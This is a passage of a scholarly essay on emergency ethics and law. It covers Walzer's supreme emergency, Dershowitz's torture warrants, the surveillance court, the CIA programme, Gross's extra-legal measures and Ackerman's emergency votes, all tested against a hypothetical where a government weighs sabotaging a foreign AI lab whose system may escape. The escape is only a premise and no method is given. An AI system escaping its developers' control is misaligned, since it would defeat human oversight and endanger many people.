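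Brian Orend, who wrote a book on Walzer's ethics of war, denies that a supreme emergency makes wrongful acts right. He sees it as a tragedy in which every option open to the state is a serious moral violation. Because its survival is at stake, the state will fight by any means, and we can at most excuse it for acting under duress. Orend compares it to a man who grabs a bystander as a shield against a murderer. The man acts wrongly, but terror may have left him hardly able to choose.

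Primoratz objects that governments don't decide like this. Political and military committees spend weeks or months discussing the bombing of cities, and they would send out any member who behaved like a terrified animal. The objection is also strong in the eight-week case, because a cabinet with two months to think can hardly plead that instinct took over.

### Emergencies without an enemy

Writers on supreme emergency nearly always assume an enemy who means harm. In a 2009 paper, Per Sandin asked whether the doctrine also covers what he calls non-antagonistic threats, such as earthquakes, asteroids and epidemics. His example is a group of poor farmers who live very close to their pigs and ducks. A deadly new flu virus is emerging among the farmers, and it will nearly wipe out "our" community. They know nothing about it, and there is no time to explain. The only way to stop it is to isolate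 them by force or make them swallow drugs that will kill some of them.

Sandin finds that a version of Walzer's doctrine seems to apply to disasters. Walzer cares about the survival of a community and its deepest values, which a flood or a virus can destroy as thoroughly as an army can.

Sandin is much more doubtful that the doctrine is defensible. He argues that communities come and go without morality dying out. He describes a case in which we could save our own small community only by doing something that killed a vast number of people, spread so thinly across the world that no other community was in danger of disappearing. If the end of a community is worse than any number of scattered deaths, we should do it, even though far more people would die than if we did nothing. Sandin finds this hard to accept.

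Walzer does set one limit, that the emergency measure must not cause a worse disaster. Sandin replies that people acting in haste will have trouble knowing whether it will. The scientists who built the first atomic bomb calculated that it could not set off a chain reaction in the whole atmosphere, but Sandin asks what would have happened if they had been wrong.

Orend's version applies to the flu as well, since people struggle to survive whatever is threatening them. Orend adds five rules for the struggle, which he presents as practical advice and not as morality:

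1. Use emergency measures only as a last resort.
2. Declare publicly what you are going to do.
3. Appeal to the international community.
4. Aim only at survival.
5. Act only with a reasonable chance of success.

Sandin shows that most of these are poor advice for someone who only wants to survive. If another option remains, the emergency hasn't arrived. A public declaration would give the farmers time to hide, and a community facing extinction should take even a tiny chance. He concludes that Orend has let morality in "through the back door". Read as moral rules, all of them except the fourth amount to weighing good and bad consequences, which requires no special doctrine. Sandin advises extreme wariness about appeals to supreme emergency, particularly when there is no enemy.

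An accident in an AI laboratory is closer to the flu than to an invasion, because the company does not want its system to escape. Sandin notes that people can also be to blame for causing a threat they did not intend. If the company's managers were warned and ignored good evidence, they would be much less innocent than the farmers, though the company's cleaners would still be about as innocent as the farmers.

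### Two answers to the eight-week case

The two doctrines differ when the danger is serious but the country would survive it. Suppose the service expects the escaped system to disrupt hospitals and kill several hundred people before engineers regain control at great expense. Under the 1973 article's standard, the head of government could be right to order the sabotage even if it required killing a guard, and she would be guilty of his death. Under the later doctrine she could not order the killing, because several hundred deaths would not destroy the community.

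If the service expects that nobody will ever regain control and that the country will be destroyed, both doctrines might permit the operation. The supreme emergency doctrine would still require much more. Walzer's politician could act on the belief that his captive "probably" knew about the bombs, but the Nazi danger in 1940 was already present, since Hitler's army had just defeated France. The sabotage would also have to make a real difference to the country's survival. A six-month delay would do that only if the government could use the time, perhaps to persuade the host state or to prepare defences.

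The answers may also depend on whether the saboteurs mean to kill anyone. Walzer designed the supreme emergency exemption for deliberate attacks on innocent people, so an explosion that only risks killing a guard might not need it. *The supreme emergency of war* (2014) argues that the exemption should also cover foreseeable killings of innocent people. If that is right, the higher threshold applies to any plan that the government expects to kill people on the site.

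Walzer has a more lenient standard for an attack on an empty building. In a 2006 preface to *Just and Unjust Wars*, he argued that a state may sometimes use preventive force short of war, such as an embargo or a no-fly zone. But he had in mind brutal regimes with a record of aggression or mass murder, whereas the host government in the eight-week case has only refused to believe a warning.

### A penalty for a secret act

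Walzer wants the leader to accept a penalty that other people help to set. If the sabotage stays secret, only a few officials know that there is anything to penalize. The head of government can suffer privately, but then, like Weber's hero, she sets her own penalty.

She could avoid some of this by committing herself before the operation. She might write down the order, her reasons and the number of deaths she expected, and lodge the document with a court that must open it on a fixed date. Daschner's note in the Frankfurt police file was a simpler record of this kind. The date should probably fall while she can still stand trial, because after twenty years she would risk little except her reputation. She could also leave office soon after the operation. She would then lose the power and glory that Walzer wants to deny to political wrongdoers, but the public wouldn't know why she had left,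 and she would be tempted to lie about it.

The dead guard's family is owed something too. According to Coady, Stephen de Wijze argues that all the citizens of a democracy must contribute to restitution, perhaps through higher taxes, when their leaders dirty their hands. A government could pay the family secretly through an intermediary. The family would get the money but no admission of who killed him, and they could not say whether the amount was enough.

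Some philosophers doubt that the leader should face any penalty. Neil Levy and Tamar Meisels have criticised the idea of punishing someone for doing what she had to do. Coady adds that if citizens share the guilt, it is hypocritical to single out their leader. Coady's objection is weaker when the operation is secret, because a leader who chose to keep the public from knowing about it can hardly claim that they share the blame.

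## Authorisation in advance: torture warrants and their critics

Walzer wants a leader to answer for a necessary crime after committing it, whereas the Harvard law professor Alan Dershowitz wants somebody to take responsibility beforehand. Under his proposal, officials could torture a captive only if a judge or a very senior official had first signed a torture warrant, much as the police need a search warrant to enter a house.

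### The challenge to Israel

In *Tortured Reasoning* (2004), Dershowitz traces the idea to the late 1980s, when he was teaching in Jerusalem and Israel's security service was using what it called "moderate physical pressure" on terrorism suspects. Interrogators typically put a smelly sack over a man's head, sat him in a very uncomfortable position and shook him hard. Dershowitz condemned these methods in his lectures, and audiences of every political persuasion responded by raising the ticking-bomb case.

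Dershowitz concluded that Israelis were using a very rare case, the ticking bomb, to justify routine pressure in interrogations. He asked them why they didn't limit the pressure to ticking-bomb cases and require interrogators to convince a judge in advance that they had one. Israeli judges were horrified at the thought of approving such treatment case by case, and the government also rejected the idea. After September 11, 2001, Dershowitz proposed the same requirement to Americans.

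### What the warrant would require

Dershowitz (2002), in *Want to torture? Get a warrant*, proposed that an applicant for a warrant should have to show an absolute need for immediate information to save lives, and probable cause to believe that the suspect had the information and was refusing to reveal it. Probable cause, the American standard for a search warrant, falls well short of proof. The warrant would allow only methods that don't endanger life. Dershowitz's example was a sterile needle under the fingernails, which his critics have quoted ever since.

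The suspect would get immunity from prosecution based on anything he said under torture. In *Is There a Torturous Road to Justice?* (2001), Dershowitz argued that the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination only stops prosecutors from using forced answers in a criminal trial of the person who gave them. Once a judge grants immunity from that use, the suspect has a legal duty to answer, and the remaining question is how hard the state may press him. Dershowitz noted that a judge can already jail him until he talks, then considered truth serum and, after that, torture.

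He recognised that torture might still violate the Constitution's guarantee of due process, which may forbid conduct that "shocks the conscience". But he doubted that decent people would be shocked by the torture of one guilty terrorist to save a thousand civilians. The warrant he proposed would not establish that the suspect was guilty, since a judge could sign it on probable cause.

Dershowitz has given different answers about who should sign torture warrants. In 2001 and 2002 he proposed a judge. In *When torture is the least evil of terrible options* (2004), he named the President, the Secretary of Defense and the Chief Justice. In a note in *The Torture Warrant* (2004), he accepts approval by the executive alone, although he sees an advantage in judges because they are supposed to balance liberty against security. The choice makes a large difference because a President who signs is approving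 a request from his own subordinates.

### An argument with an "if" in it

Dershowitz says he opposes torture and wants less of it, but he argues that if it is going to happen, it is better for a named person to approve it openly, in writing and within limits. He thinks that if a democracy faced a real ticking bomb, its officials would torture the captive whatever the law said, and the public would approve. When he asks audiences whether this would happen, almost nobody disagrees, though they are divided about whether it should. He prefers open approval because officials who torture in secret follow no standards, and their superiors can deny knowing about it.

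Someone who thinks torture is always wrong could accept this conclusion, just as a pacifist can want soldiers to obey the laws of war. William Schulz, then the head of Amnesty International USA, asked Dershowitz whether he would also favour warrants for police brutality, police perjury and prisoner rape. Dershowitz answered with "a heuristic yes", provided that a warrant would bring these things under judicial control.

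Some critics doubt that he really opposes torture. *The Woes of a Torture Lawyer* (Harper's, 2009) describes a routine in which he says he personally opposes it and then supplies legal justifications for it. The argument doesn't depend on his sincerity, though, and its factual premise is more open to attack.

Dershowitz claims that Americans would torture in a true ticking-bomb case and that American interrogators were already torturing people. By his own account, the United States had never had a true ticking-bomb case, so the existing torture must have been of some other kind. A judge who followed his rules would refuse a warrant for nearly all of it, so warrants would reduce torture only if interrogators stopped when they couldn't get one. Dershowitz writes that a warrant requirement would probably reduce torture "if properly enforced", but properly enforcing the existing ban would probably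 reduce it too.

### Scarry's test of certainty

In *Five Errors in the Reasoning of Alan Dershowitz*, the literary scholar Elaine Scarry (2004) accepts that someone might one day have to torture a captive to save a city. She thinks that person should act without any promise of immunity and then try to persuade a jury that the case was exceptional. In her view, an official who is sure enough to torture should be willing to go to prison for it. Soldiers give their lives for others fairly often, so she finds it strange to assume that nobody would give up their liberty to save a city.

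The risk of prison also makes the official examine the evidence. Suppose an interrogator feels certain that his captive knows where the bomb is, but finds that he isn't sure enough to risk his own freedom on it. Scarry says he should then revise his estimate of what torture would achieve. She argues that a warrant removes this check unless the judge who signs it also agrees to go to jail.

Dershowitz replies that juries would judge the interrogator by the result. No prosecutor would charge an interrogator who acted on a bigoted hunch if the captive turned out to know about the bomb, but a jury might convict one who had excellent evidence if the captive knew nothing. Accountability ought to depend on what the official knew and intended at the time, and a warrant application records at least what he claimed to know.

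The cases partly support him. He cites an American case in which police officers choked a kidnapper until he told them where his victim was. Nobody charged them, and in 1984 an appeals court called them "concerned officers acting in a reasonable manner". The Frankfurt case is a counterexample, since German prosecutors charged Daschner even though his threat worked. But the boy was dead, and they might not have charged Daschner if the boy had been found alive. *Torture Warrants and the Rule of Law*, which prefers judgment afterwards to warrants, concedes that this approach works only if somebody prosecutes the torturers.

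Dershowitz also objects to leaving the choice to whoever is present. On the morning of September 11, American officials had to consider shooting down hijacked airliners. If there was time to ask a superior, nobody would want an anonymous pilot to decide that alone and then risk being convicted by a jury. Dershowitz thinks the highest available official should make such decisions. His argument is persuasive about who should decide, but it doesn't explain why that official should be protected from a jury's verdict.

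Scarry doubts that a warrant would make anyone more accountable. People who torture without one would leave no more of a record than they do now. A warrant would create a record, but it would also give permission, so the public could no longer punish the acts it learned about. She points out that search warrants have historically protected officers against claims of trespass.

### Allen on speed and loopholes

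In *Warrant to Torture?*, the political theorist Jonathan Allen (2005) finds the proposal inconsistent because the case for torture depends on extreme urgency, while the case for warrants depends on careful scrutiny. Compiling evidence and having a judge read it both take time, so the bomb may go off before a careful judge has decided. A procedure fast enough to be useful wouldn't restrain anyone much.

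Dershowitz offers an answer in *Warming Up to Torture* (2006), although he doesn't address it to Allen. A judge could issue a preliminary warrant within minutes, and a more thorough review would follow. This solves the problem of speed by delaying most of the scrutiny until after the torture. The only check beforehand is the judge's signature, which still has some value if the judge will have to defend it.

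Allen also expects the limits on torture warrants to weaken as officials dispute what counts as "nonlethal" or as severe pain. Dershowitz is vague about the evidence required, which is "compelling" in one place and "probable cause" in another. Allen adds, following the law professor Seth Kreimer, that agents would apply for warrants almost indiscriminately, because applying passes the responsibility to a judge and they could be blamed for an attack if they didn't apply.

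The historical evidence is thin. Dershowitz cites sixteenth- and seventeenth-century England, where the Privy Council authorised torture to uncover plots. Allen replies that the English practice was brief and never became bureaucratic, whereas France's public, bureaucratic system lasted much longer. This is some evidence that formal procedure prolongs torture, but a comparison of two early modern monarchies can't show what a modern court would do.

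Allen would keep the ban on torture, though he doesn't claim that torture is always inexcusable. Officials who broke the ban would face public hearings and penalties, which a court might suspend or a pardon might remove. He admits that if this happened often, it would look like hypocrisy.

### Whether a warrant makes torture respectable

Many of Dershowitz's opponents agree with him that torture could be justified in a ticking-bomb case and disagree only about whether the law should authorise it. He reports that the civil liberties lawyers Floyd Abrams and Harvey Silverglate told him they would want non-lethal torture used if it could prevent thousands of deaths, but did not want the legal system to recognise it. Judge Richard Posner would keep the formal ban on the understanding that nobody will enforce it in extreme circumstances. He argues that if rules permit torture, some officials will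 explore the outer limits of those rules, and torture will become regular practice.

Dershowitz thinks the strongest argument against his proposal for torture warrants comes from Justice Robert Jackson's dissent in *Korematsu* (1944), in which the Supreme Court upheld the removal of Japanese Americans from their homes during the Second World War. Jackson argued that a military order lasts no longer than the emergency, while a court ruling that approves it creates a principle that "lies about like a loaded weapon" for any later official to use.

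Dershowitz answers that the ruling became infamous because the Court endorsed the order. If the Court had declined to review it, he says, the lesson would have been that nobody reviews what the executive does in an emergency. Similarly, he thinks open official discussion of interrogation methods in Israel led to the court decision that banned them.

This argument has some force, since people can attack a published ruling more easily than a secret practice. But the ruling's infamy came too late to help the people in the camps, and the Supreme Court did not repudiate *Korematsu* until 2018. Dershowitz also wrote in 2001 that police with limited authority to torture are known to expand its use, which gives his opponents some support. He prefers to legitimise one specific practice and control it because he thinks the alternative legitimises lawlessness in general, but this preference is reasonable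 only if the control works.

### The surveillance court

The closest existing model for a torture-warrant court is probably the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. Congress created it in 1978 to approve surveillance of suspected spies and terrorists inside the United States. Its judges sit in secret and normally hear only from the government. Scarry reports that in 25 years it had refused one of an estimated 25,000 warrant requests, and concludes that a torture court on this model would restrain nobody.

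Dershowitz replies that the number of refusals doesn't show how much a warrant requirement restrains officials, because they don't make requests they expect a judge to reject. In the early 1960s, when the Attorney General could approve national security wiretaps himself, the government is alleged to have tapped Martin Luther King's phones. Dershowitz doubts that any agent would ask a judge for such a wiretap today. In 2001 the government did not seek a national security warrant against Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student who had little interest in learning to land, because its lawyers thought a judge would refuse.

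The Moussaoui case suggests that a court can restrain officials without refusing a request. But it is an awkward example, because a warrant requirement stops some good operations as well as bad ones. Moussaoui turned out to be an al-Qaeda conspirator, and a search might have been useful.

Later figures make the court look less passive. The federal courts' administrative office counted 1,614 applications in 2017. The judges granted 1,147 as submitted, modified 391, denied 50 in part and denied 26 completely, so they changed about a quarter and rejected fewer than two per cent outright. These counts aren't directly comparable with Scarry's because they include applications that the government withdrew after a judge signalled a refusal.

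A judge can read closely and still approve a bad application if the facts in it are wrong. The court approved four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. In December 2019 the Justice Department's Inspector General reported finding 17 significant errors and omissions in them, most of which made the case against Page look stronger than it was. An FBI lawyer had also altered an email about Page's past contact with the CIA.

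In March 2020 the Inspector General reported on a sample of 29 other applications. FBI rules require a file of documents supporting each factual claim, but for four applications the FBI could not find the file or may never have made one. He found errors or unsupported statements in all of the other 25. The sample shows that the FBI was careless in preparing applications the court relied on, but not that the judges would have refused the warrants, since the Justice Department later classed nearly all of these problems as immaterial.

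This record partly supports each side. Dershowitz is right that written applications matter, because the Inspector General could compare them with the files, which nobody can do with a superior's unwritten approval. But the court didn't catch the errors, and it had been approving applications for four decades before an investigation into a presidential campaign led anyone to check them so thoroughly. A torture court would usually be even less likely to catch a mistake, since it would have only minutes to decide and the captive's lawyer, if he had one, might know nothing.

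### The CIA's legal opinions

The CIA's interrogation programme after 2001 had a different kind of advance approval, based on legal opinions. In August 2002 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, told the CIA that it could lawfully use ten harsh methods on a prisoner, Abu Zubaydah. One was waterboarding, in which interrogators pour water over a cloth on a man's face so that he feels he is drowning. The lawyers relied on facts supplied by the CIA, which later used the methods on other prisoners.

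The department's legal opinions protected officers much as a warrant would have. According to the Independent Institute's *Silverglate on Letting Torturers Off*, Silverglate argued that a CIA agent acting in good faith could safely follow the department's advice as a binding legal opinion. In 2009 Attorney General Eric Holder announced that he would not prosecute officers who had stayed within the advice. Scarry had predicted that warrants would have this effect, with approval in advance preventing later judgment.

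In December 2014 the Senate Intelligence Committee published a 500-page summary of its study of the CIA's detention and interrogation programme. Senator Dianne Feinstein told the Senate that the CIA had held at least 119 people (Congressional Record, *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation*, 2014). *The torture program even bigger failure than we thought* (McBride, 2014) reports that the agency had wrongly held at least 26 of them and kept most of those for months after deciding that it should release them. *Senate releases cia torture report diane feinstein bush obama* (techyes, 2014) reports that the agency used its "enhanced" interrogation methods, the harshest it had, on 39 prisoners.

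The committee also examined 20 supposed successes of the programme and found the CIA's claims about them wrong in fundamental respects. Some of the information credited to the programme was false, and some had come from prisoners under ordinary questioning. CNN quotes the committee's conclusion that the interrogations were "far worse than the CIA represented to policymakers". On that account, the people responsible for supervising the programme did not know how harsh it was.

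The CIA disputed the study, arguing that the methods were necessary, even if harsh, and had helped to find Osama bin Laden, as PBS's *The CIA Torture Report* recounts. MPR News' *Report says CIA misled Senate, White House on interrogation program* (2014) quotes dissenting senators as saying that John Brennan had called the study a "prosecutor's brief" before he became the agency's director. In December 2014, Brennan maintained that the programme had produced useful intelligence, but said it was unknowable whether the harsh methods had produced it. This weakens the case for torture warrants, because an applicant would have to show beforehand that torture was absolutely needed, and the head of the CIA could not tell even years later whether it had made the difference.

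Dershowitz could fairly say that the CIA's programme was not his system, because the lawyers worked for the same executive that wanted the interrogations, no neutral judge looked at any prisoner's case, and the public knew nothing. But he had accepted that explicit approval by the executive would serve the same democratic values. He also argued in 2004 that the abuses at Abu Ghraib happened because nobody had to authorise them in writing, and he doubted that any President or Secretary of Defense would have signed for them. In the CIA's programme, senior lawyers did sign approvals for waterboarding. The executive version of his proposal therefore looks weak, though nobody has tried the version with an independent judge.

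### A warrant for sabotage

Suppose that in the eight-week case the head of government had to persuade a panel of judges before she could disable the company's facility. Allen's objection about speed would largely disappear, since the panel could spend a week on the evidence and still leave seven for everything else. Dershowitz's point about timing would also apply, because the application would record what the government knew before anyone learned whether the operation had killed someone. Later investigators could judge the decision by that record.

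However, the conditional argument needs a new premise, that governments would sabotage foreign AI companies whatever the law said. A show of hands about torturing terrorists is no evidence for this. If governments would not carry out such sabotage without legal permission, a warrant procedure could create the practice.

The panel would have a worse version of the surveillance court's problem. It would hear only from the service that wants to act, because inviting the company to reply would give the operation away. The law professor Sanford Levinson, whom Allen also criticises, wanted the person facing torture to be in court so that the judge could not treat the decision as an abstract one. None of the forty people on site could attend the panel's hearing. The government could appoint someone with a security clearance to argue against the operation, as the surveillance court has been able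 to do with outside lawyers since 2015. That person would need engineers as well as lawyers, because nobody can check whether an AI system is going to escape by looking in a file, as an inspector can with a claim about Carter Page.

A sabotage warrant would also lose much of the openness that Dershowitz values. He allows for this by suggesting that special cabinet committees or judicial panels could approve emergency measures in temporary secrecy. He also proposes testing whether officials are prepared to have the act disclosed, perhaps after a delay. A fixed publication date, as for a leader's sealed record of her order, would turn this test into a rule, although a government that fears retaliation will want to postpone publication.

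A torture warrant at least offers the captive a choice, because he can talk and keep his immunity. The nearest equivalent for the company would be a final private warning to stop. That would be fairer than an attack without notice and might work, but it would also give the company a reason to post more guards. The cleaners would have no choice unless somebody warned them to stay away.

Judges also have less authority over sabotage abroad. An American judge who signs a search warrant has power over both the police and the householder, but a panel that approves an attack on a foreign laboratory has power only over its own government. Posner's worry about exceptions becoming regular practice then applies between governments. If one country sets up a sabotage court, its rivals can do the same, with judges who trust their own intelligence services just as readily.

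If the company rebuilds after the six-month delay, the service will come back for another warrant, and the panel will already have accepted most of its case. Errors in the Page applications rose from seven in the first to seventeen by the last renewal. Giving each new request to judges who had not approved the previous one might not prevent this, since four different judges signed the Page applications.

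## Acting outside the law and answering for it afterwards

Scarry and Allen would refuse the interrogator a warrant and let other people judge him after he broke the law. This idea is much older than the debate about torture. John Locke set out a version of it in seventeenth-century England. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the law professor Oren Gross turned it into a detailed proposal in *Chaos and Rules* (2003).

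### Locke's prerogative

In the *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke gives rulers a power called prerogative, which lets them act for the public good "without the prescription of the law, and sometimes even against it". He argues that legislatures are slow and not always in session, and that nobody can write laws that foresee every accident. When a house is on fire, for example, someone may have to pull down an innocent neighbour's house to stop the flames, even if the law forbids it.

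Locke says little about how anyone should check this power. He expects people to tolerate it while the ruler is plainly working for their good, and he thinks they can easily tell whether the ruler is doing so. If a ruler abuses the power and will not give way, no judge on earth can settle the matter, and the people can only "appeal to heaven", which in practice means revolt. Locke also saw that good rulers could do lasting damage, because their subjects let them break the law freely and worse successors then claimed the same freedom as a right.

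Gross agrees that a ruler may have to act outside the law but thinks Locke trusts rulers too much. Locke treats the public as having consented in advance to whatever serves its good, so a ruler who acted for that good has nothing more to answer for. Locke's theory also gives little support to the sabotage in the eight-week case, because he describes prerogative as the people's permission to their own rulers, and the people of the host state have not given another country's leader permission to destroy anything.

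### Captain Little and President Lincoln

Early American leaders took up Locke's idea but wanted officials to seek approval after each act. In 1807 a British frigate attacked an American ship while Congress was in recess. President Thomas Jefferson bought munitions with money Congress had not authorised, then asked it to approve the spending. He compared an official in this position to a guardian who makes an unauthorised but profitable deal for a child. The child may disavow the deal after growing up, and the guardian must then get out of trouble as best he can.

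Gross also describes the case of Captain George Little, who seized a Danish merchant ship sailing from a French port during hostilities between the United States and France. Congress had authorised the seizure of ships sailing to French ports, but President John Adams had ordered the navy to seize ships leaving them as well. In 1804 the Supreme Court held that the President's order could not make the seizure lawful and that Little owed damages. Congress later reimbursed him. The law therefore stayed the same, the foreign owners were compensated, and the legislature decided who should bear the cost. An attack on a foreign laboratory could be handled in the same way, although a court can compensate a ship's owner more fully than the family of a guard killed in the attack.

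President Abraham Lincoln's suspension of habeas corpus is a more famous but less exact example. Habeas corpus lets a prisoner demand that a court decide whether his detention is lawful. In April 1861, just after the Civil War began and while Congress was out of session, Lincoln let the army suspend it between Philadelphia and Washington. Chief Justice Roger Taney ruled that only Congress could do this, and Lincoln ignored the ruling. In July, Lincoln asked Congress whether he should have let all the other laws go unexecuted and the government collapse to avoid violating this one.

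Lincoln never fully admitted to breaking the law. He told Congress that he had taken some emergency measures "whether strictly legal or not", trusting it to ratify them. He defended suspending habeas corpus by arguing that the Constitution allows it during a rebellion and doesn't say who may order it. By 1864 he was claiming that an unconstitutional measure might become lawful if it was indispensable to saving the nation, in which case Congress would not need to ratify it.

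Congress approved Lincoln's army and militia measures in August 1861. It did not pass an act on habeas corpus until 1863, when it also gave officials immunity for what they had done. By then the army had been holding civilians without trial for nearly two years. Gross adds that presidents since Lincoln have claimed that the Constitution already gives them emergency powers, and a president who claims this does not need to ask for forgiveness afterwards.

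### Gross's four steps

Gross rejects two better-known ways of dealing with an emergency. A government can promise to obey its ordinary law whatever happens, but he thinks only a naive person or a hypocrite would believe the promise, since constitutional arguments have rarely constrained a government that felt seriously threatened. Or it can bend the law through emergency statutes or generous readings by judges. This is more honest, but emergency powers tend to outlast the emergency and spread into ordinary law.

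He would leave the law alone and let officials break it at their own risk. His model, which he calls extra-legal measures, works like this:

1. The ban stays in force and has no exceptions.
2. An official who thinks that only breaking it will avert a catastrophe breaks it, without permission from anyone.
3. She openly admits what she did and why, and that it was illegal.
4. The public, directly or through the legislature, either ratifies the act or refuses to.

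If the public refuses to ratify what an official did, she may have to resign, or face impeachment, a lawsuit or a criminal trial. Ratification could take the form of a law protecting her from the courts, like the one the US Congress passed in 1863, or a pardon, or her re-election after a campaign in which voters argued about what she had done. Prosecutors might also decline to charge her, or a jury might refuse to convict. If the public never decides, she remains liable. Even if the public ratifies her action, it may still be unlawful, and the people she harmed may still claim compensation.

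Walzer could find nobody to punish a leader with dirty hands, and Gross gives that job to the public. He also thinks the model would help judges, because a judge who knows that officials can step outside the law in an extreme case has less reason to write an exception into it. Justice Joseph Story took this view in 1824, in a case about another seized ship. He accepted that the executive might need to go beyond the law to prevent irreparable harm, and expected the legislature to indemnify it. The court only had to decide whether anyone had broken the law and, if so, compensate the injured party.

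One objection Gross takes seriously is that citizens will follow their government's example when it breaks the law, as Justice Louis Brandeis warned in 1928. If lawbreaking becomes a habit, a legislature can't end it by repeal, as it could a bad emergency statute. Another objection is that the public might ratify something monstrous. Gross admits that his model sets no limit on what the public may ratify, but replies that no constitution can save a people who have stopped caring about liberty. That may be true, but a public that values its own liberty can still care very little about the liberty of foreigners.

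### Why an uncertain penalty should deter

The official has to act before she knows how the public will respond. People may decide later that the danger was exaggerated, or that a lawful method would have worked. They may agree with her on both points and still think the rule was too important to break. They may also judge her wrongly. Gross argues that this uncertainty deters officials from acting illegally unless the stakes are very high. The more serious the wrong, the less she can count on forgiveness. Scarry makes a similar argument about the interrogator who must risk prison, but Gross relies on the whole public and not only on a jury.

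If the official faces ten years in prison and thinks there is a one in five chance of serving them, the deterrent is an expected sentence of two years. She might accept that to save a city, but probably not to make an investigation go faster. The expected sentence would fall to almost nothing if she knew that the public would always forgive her, but if she knew that it never would, even a good official might not act to save the city. Gross's model therefore works only if the public sometimes punishes and sometimes forgives, depending partly on the official's reasons.

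The public may be too forgiving of officials who break the law. Gross cites another scholar's warning that the political process will almost always support a popular president, even at the expense of an unpopular minority. He also admits that when Americans sue federal officials for violating their constitutional rights, the government pays the damages almost automatically. He defends such lawsuits as a model of personal liability, but officials who expect the government to pay have little reason to fear them.

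Dershowitz's complaint that juries judge by the result also applies to voters. In the eight-week case, though, even the result might be unclear. If the sabotage succeeded, the system would not escape during the delay, and nobody could be certain that it would have escaped without the sabotage.

### Schmitt, Posner and Vermeule

Some writers expect much less of law in an emergency. The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi party, wrote in 1922 that the sovereign is whoever decides on the exception. He meant that general rules depend on a normal situation, and no rule can settle in advance when that situation has broken down or what to do then. Somebody has to decide both, and in his view that person holds the real power in the state, whatever powers the constitution gives to parliaments and courts.

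Gross shares Schmitt's doubt that law can anticipate every crisis, but he calls Schmitt's theory normatively unsound. Under Gross's model, an official who breaks the law in a crisis is still bound by it, and other people decide afterwards what happens to her, whereas Schmitt's sovereign suspends the law and answers to nobody. In *Models of extra-legality*, Gross and Ní Aoláin (2009) also distinguish their model from political realism. Some realists argue that a democracy need not obey legal rules when fighting terrorists who ignore them, but Gross wants the official to break the law openly so that everyone else keeps taking it seriously.

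The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule defend a milder view than Schmitt's. In a 2007 book on terrorism, they argue that governments always trade some liberty for some security, and that a threat changes the best balance between the two. They think judges are unlikely to improve on the executive's decisions, because the executive can act faster and in secret, and has most of the information. Courts and legislatures should therefore defer to the executive until the emergency ends, as they usually have in the past. Posner and Vermeule also doubt that emergency powers inevitably become permanent, since American governments have often given them up after a war.

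Their argument is strongest when a judge has to second-guess an urgent operation from a few classified pages. It is weaker in the eight-week case, because the executive's advantage is supposed to come from its information. If its only information is one source's account of how a machine will behave, extra speed and secrecy will not make the forecast more accurate. Posner and Vermeule later argued that public opinion and elections restrain presidents more effectively than law does, but voters can do this only for actions they know about.

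### Three replies

The legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus thinks law can govern emergencies if judges, legislators and officials design institutions to do so. A special tribunal, for example, could hear secret evidence and give the suspect a lawyer with a security clearance. Dyzenhaus distinguishes a legal black hole, where officials act without any legal control, from a grey hole, where the controls are so weak that officials can do almost as they like. He thinks grey holes are worse because they make arbitrary power look lawful. His position therefore supports a panel with real access to the evidence and the power to refuse requests, but not a secret panel that approves every request.

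British judges gave his view some support in 2004. After September 11, Parliament had allowed the government to detain foreigners suspected of terrorism indefinitely without trial. The House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted that there was an emergency but ruled that the detention was disproportionate and discriminatory. The next year, Parliament replaced the detention with restrictions that also applied to citizens. The judges had to assess how the government treated people in British prisons, which is much easier than assessing whether a foreign AI system will escape.

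The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben is more pessimistic than Dyzenhaus. He argues that the state of exception has become a normal way of governing. His main example is the February 1933 decree that suspended civil liberties in Germany, which Hitler kept in force throughout his rule. Agamben saw the same tendency in the American detentions after September 11. Israel also fits the pattern in one respect, since it has been under an official state of emergency since 1948. But Agamben's account is too general to explain why some emergencies end. Posner and Vermeule can point to cases such as Britain, which gave up most of its wartime powers after 1945.

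Bruce Ackerman, a Yale law professor, criticised Gross in 2004. He thinks that officials who treat breaking the law as a virtue just after a terrorist attack may cause further panic and establish permanent arbitrary rule. He also denies that such an attack usually threatens the survival of a Western democracy. He would rather let the legislature grant emergency powers that become harder to renew over time.

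Under Ackerman's scheme, the executive could use the powers alone for one week if the legislature was in session, or for at most two weeks if it was not. Each later stage needs a vote:

| Stage of the emergency | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| First two or three months | Simple majority |
| Next two months | 60 per cent |
| Two months after that | 70 per cent |
| Every later renewal | 80 per cent |

By the last stage, just over a fifth of the legislators could end the emergency. Ackerman expects this to make the government more careful from the start, since it will soon need votes from its opponents. He took some inspiration from the Roman Republic, where a dictator served for at most six months. By his account, about ninety men held the office over three centuries, and none broke that rule. He would also compensate innocent people for time spent in detention.

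The scheme suits powers that a government uses for months, such as detention. It would do little to control the sabotage in the eight-week case, which could be over in a night, before any vote. It might control a campaign of repeated attacks better, because the government would need more votes each time the company rebuilt. But legislators would have to debate the attacks while they were still going on, and the host state would be following the debate.

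### Israel's interrogators

Israel has tried judging such acts afterwards for decades. In 1987 a commission led by Moshe Landau, a former president of the Supreme Court, investigated the internal security service, usually called Shin Bet. It found that interrogators had used physical pressure for years and had lied about it in court. The commission considered letting the service work outside the law but refused, warning in its report, which Gross quotes, that "rot in one place is liable to spread and engulf the entire structure". Instead it concluded that the criminal law's defence of necessity, a defence for individuals, could cover a moderate degree of physical pressure. It set out the permitted methods in secret guidelines, in effect giving the agency permission to use them.

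The Supreme Court, sitting as the High Court of Justice, withdrew that permission on 6 September 1999. It ruled that the government had no general authority to let interrogators use force, and that the necessity defence could not create one. But an interrogator charged with using force in a ticking-bomb case might still plead necessity, and the Attorney General could issue guidelines on when to prosecute. The judges worried about the ruling's effect on security, and their president, Aharon Barak, wrote that judges are themselves judged when they try a case.

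The court also took a broad view of imminence. It said that the need to act must be immediate, but the bomb could be days or even weeks from exploding, provided that the danger was certain and there was no other way to prevent it. A danger eight weeks away could perhaps be close enough in time, but a forecast that a machine might escape does not show that the danger is certain.

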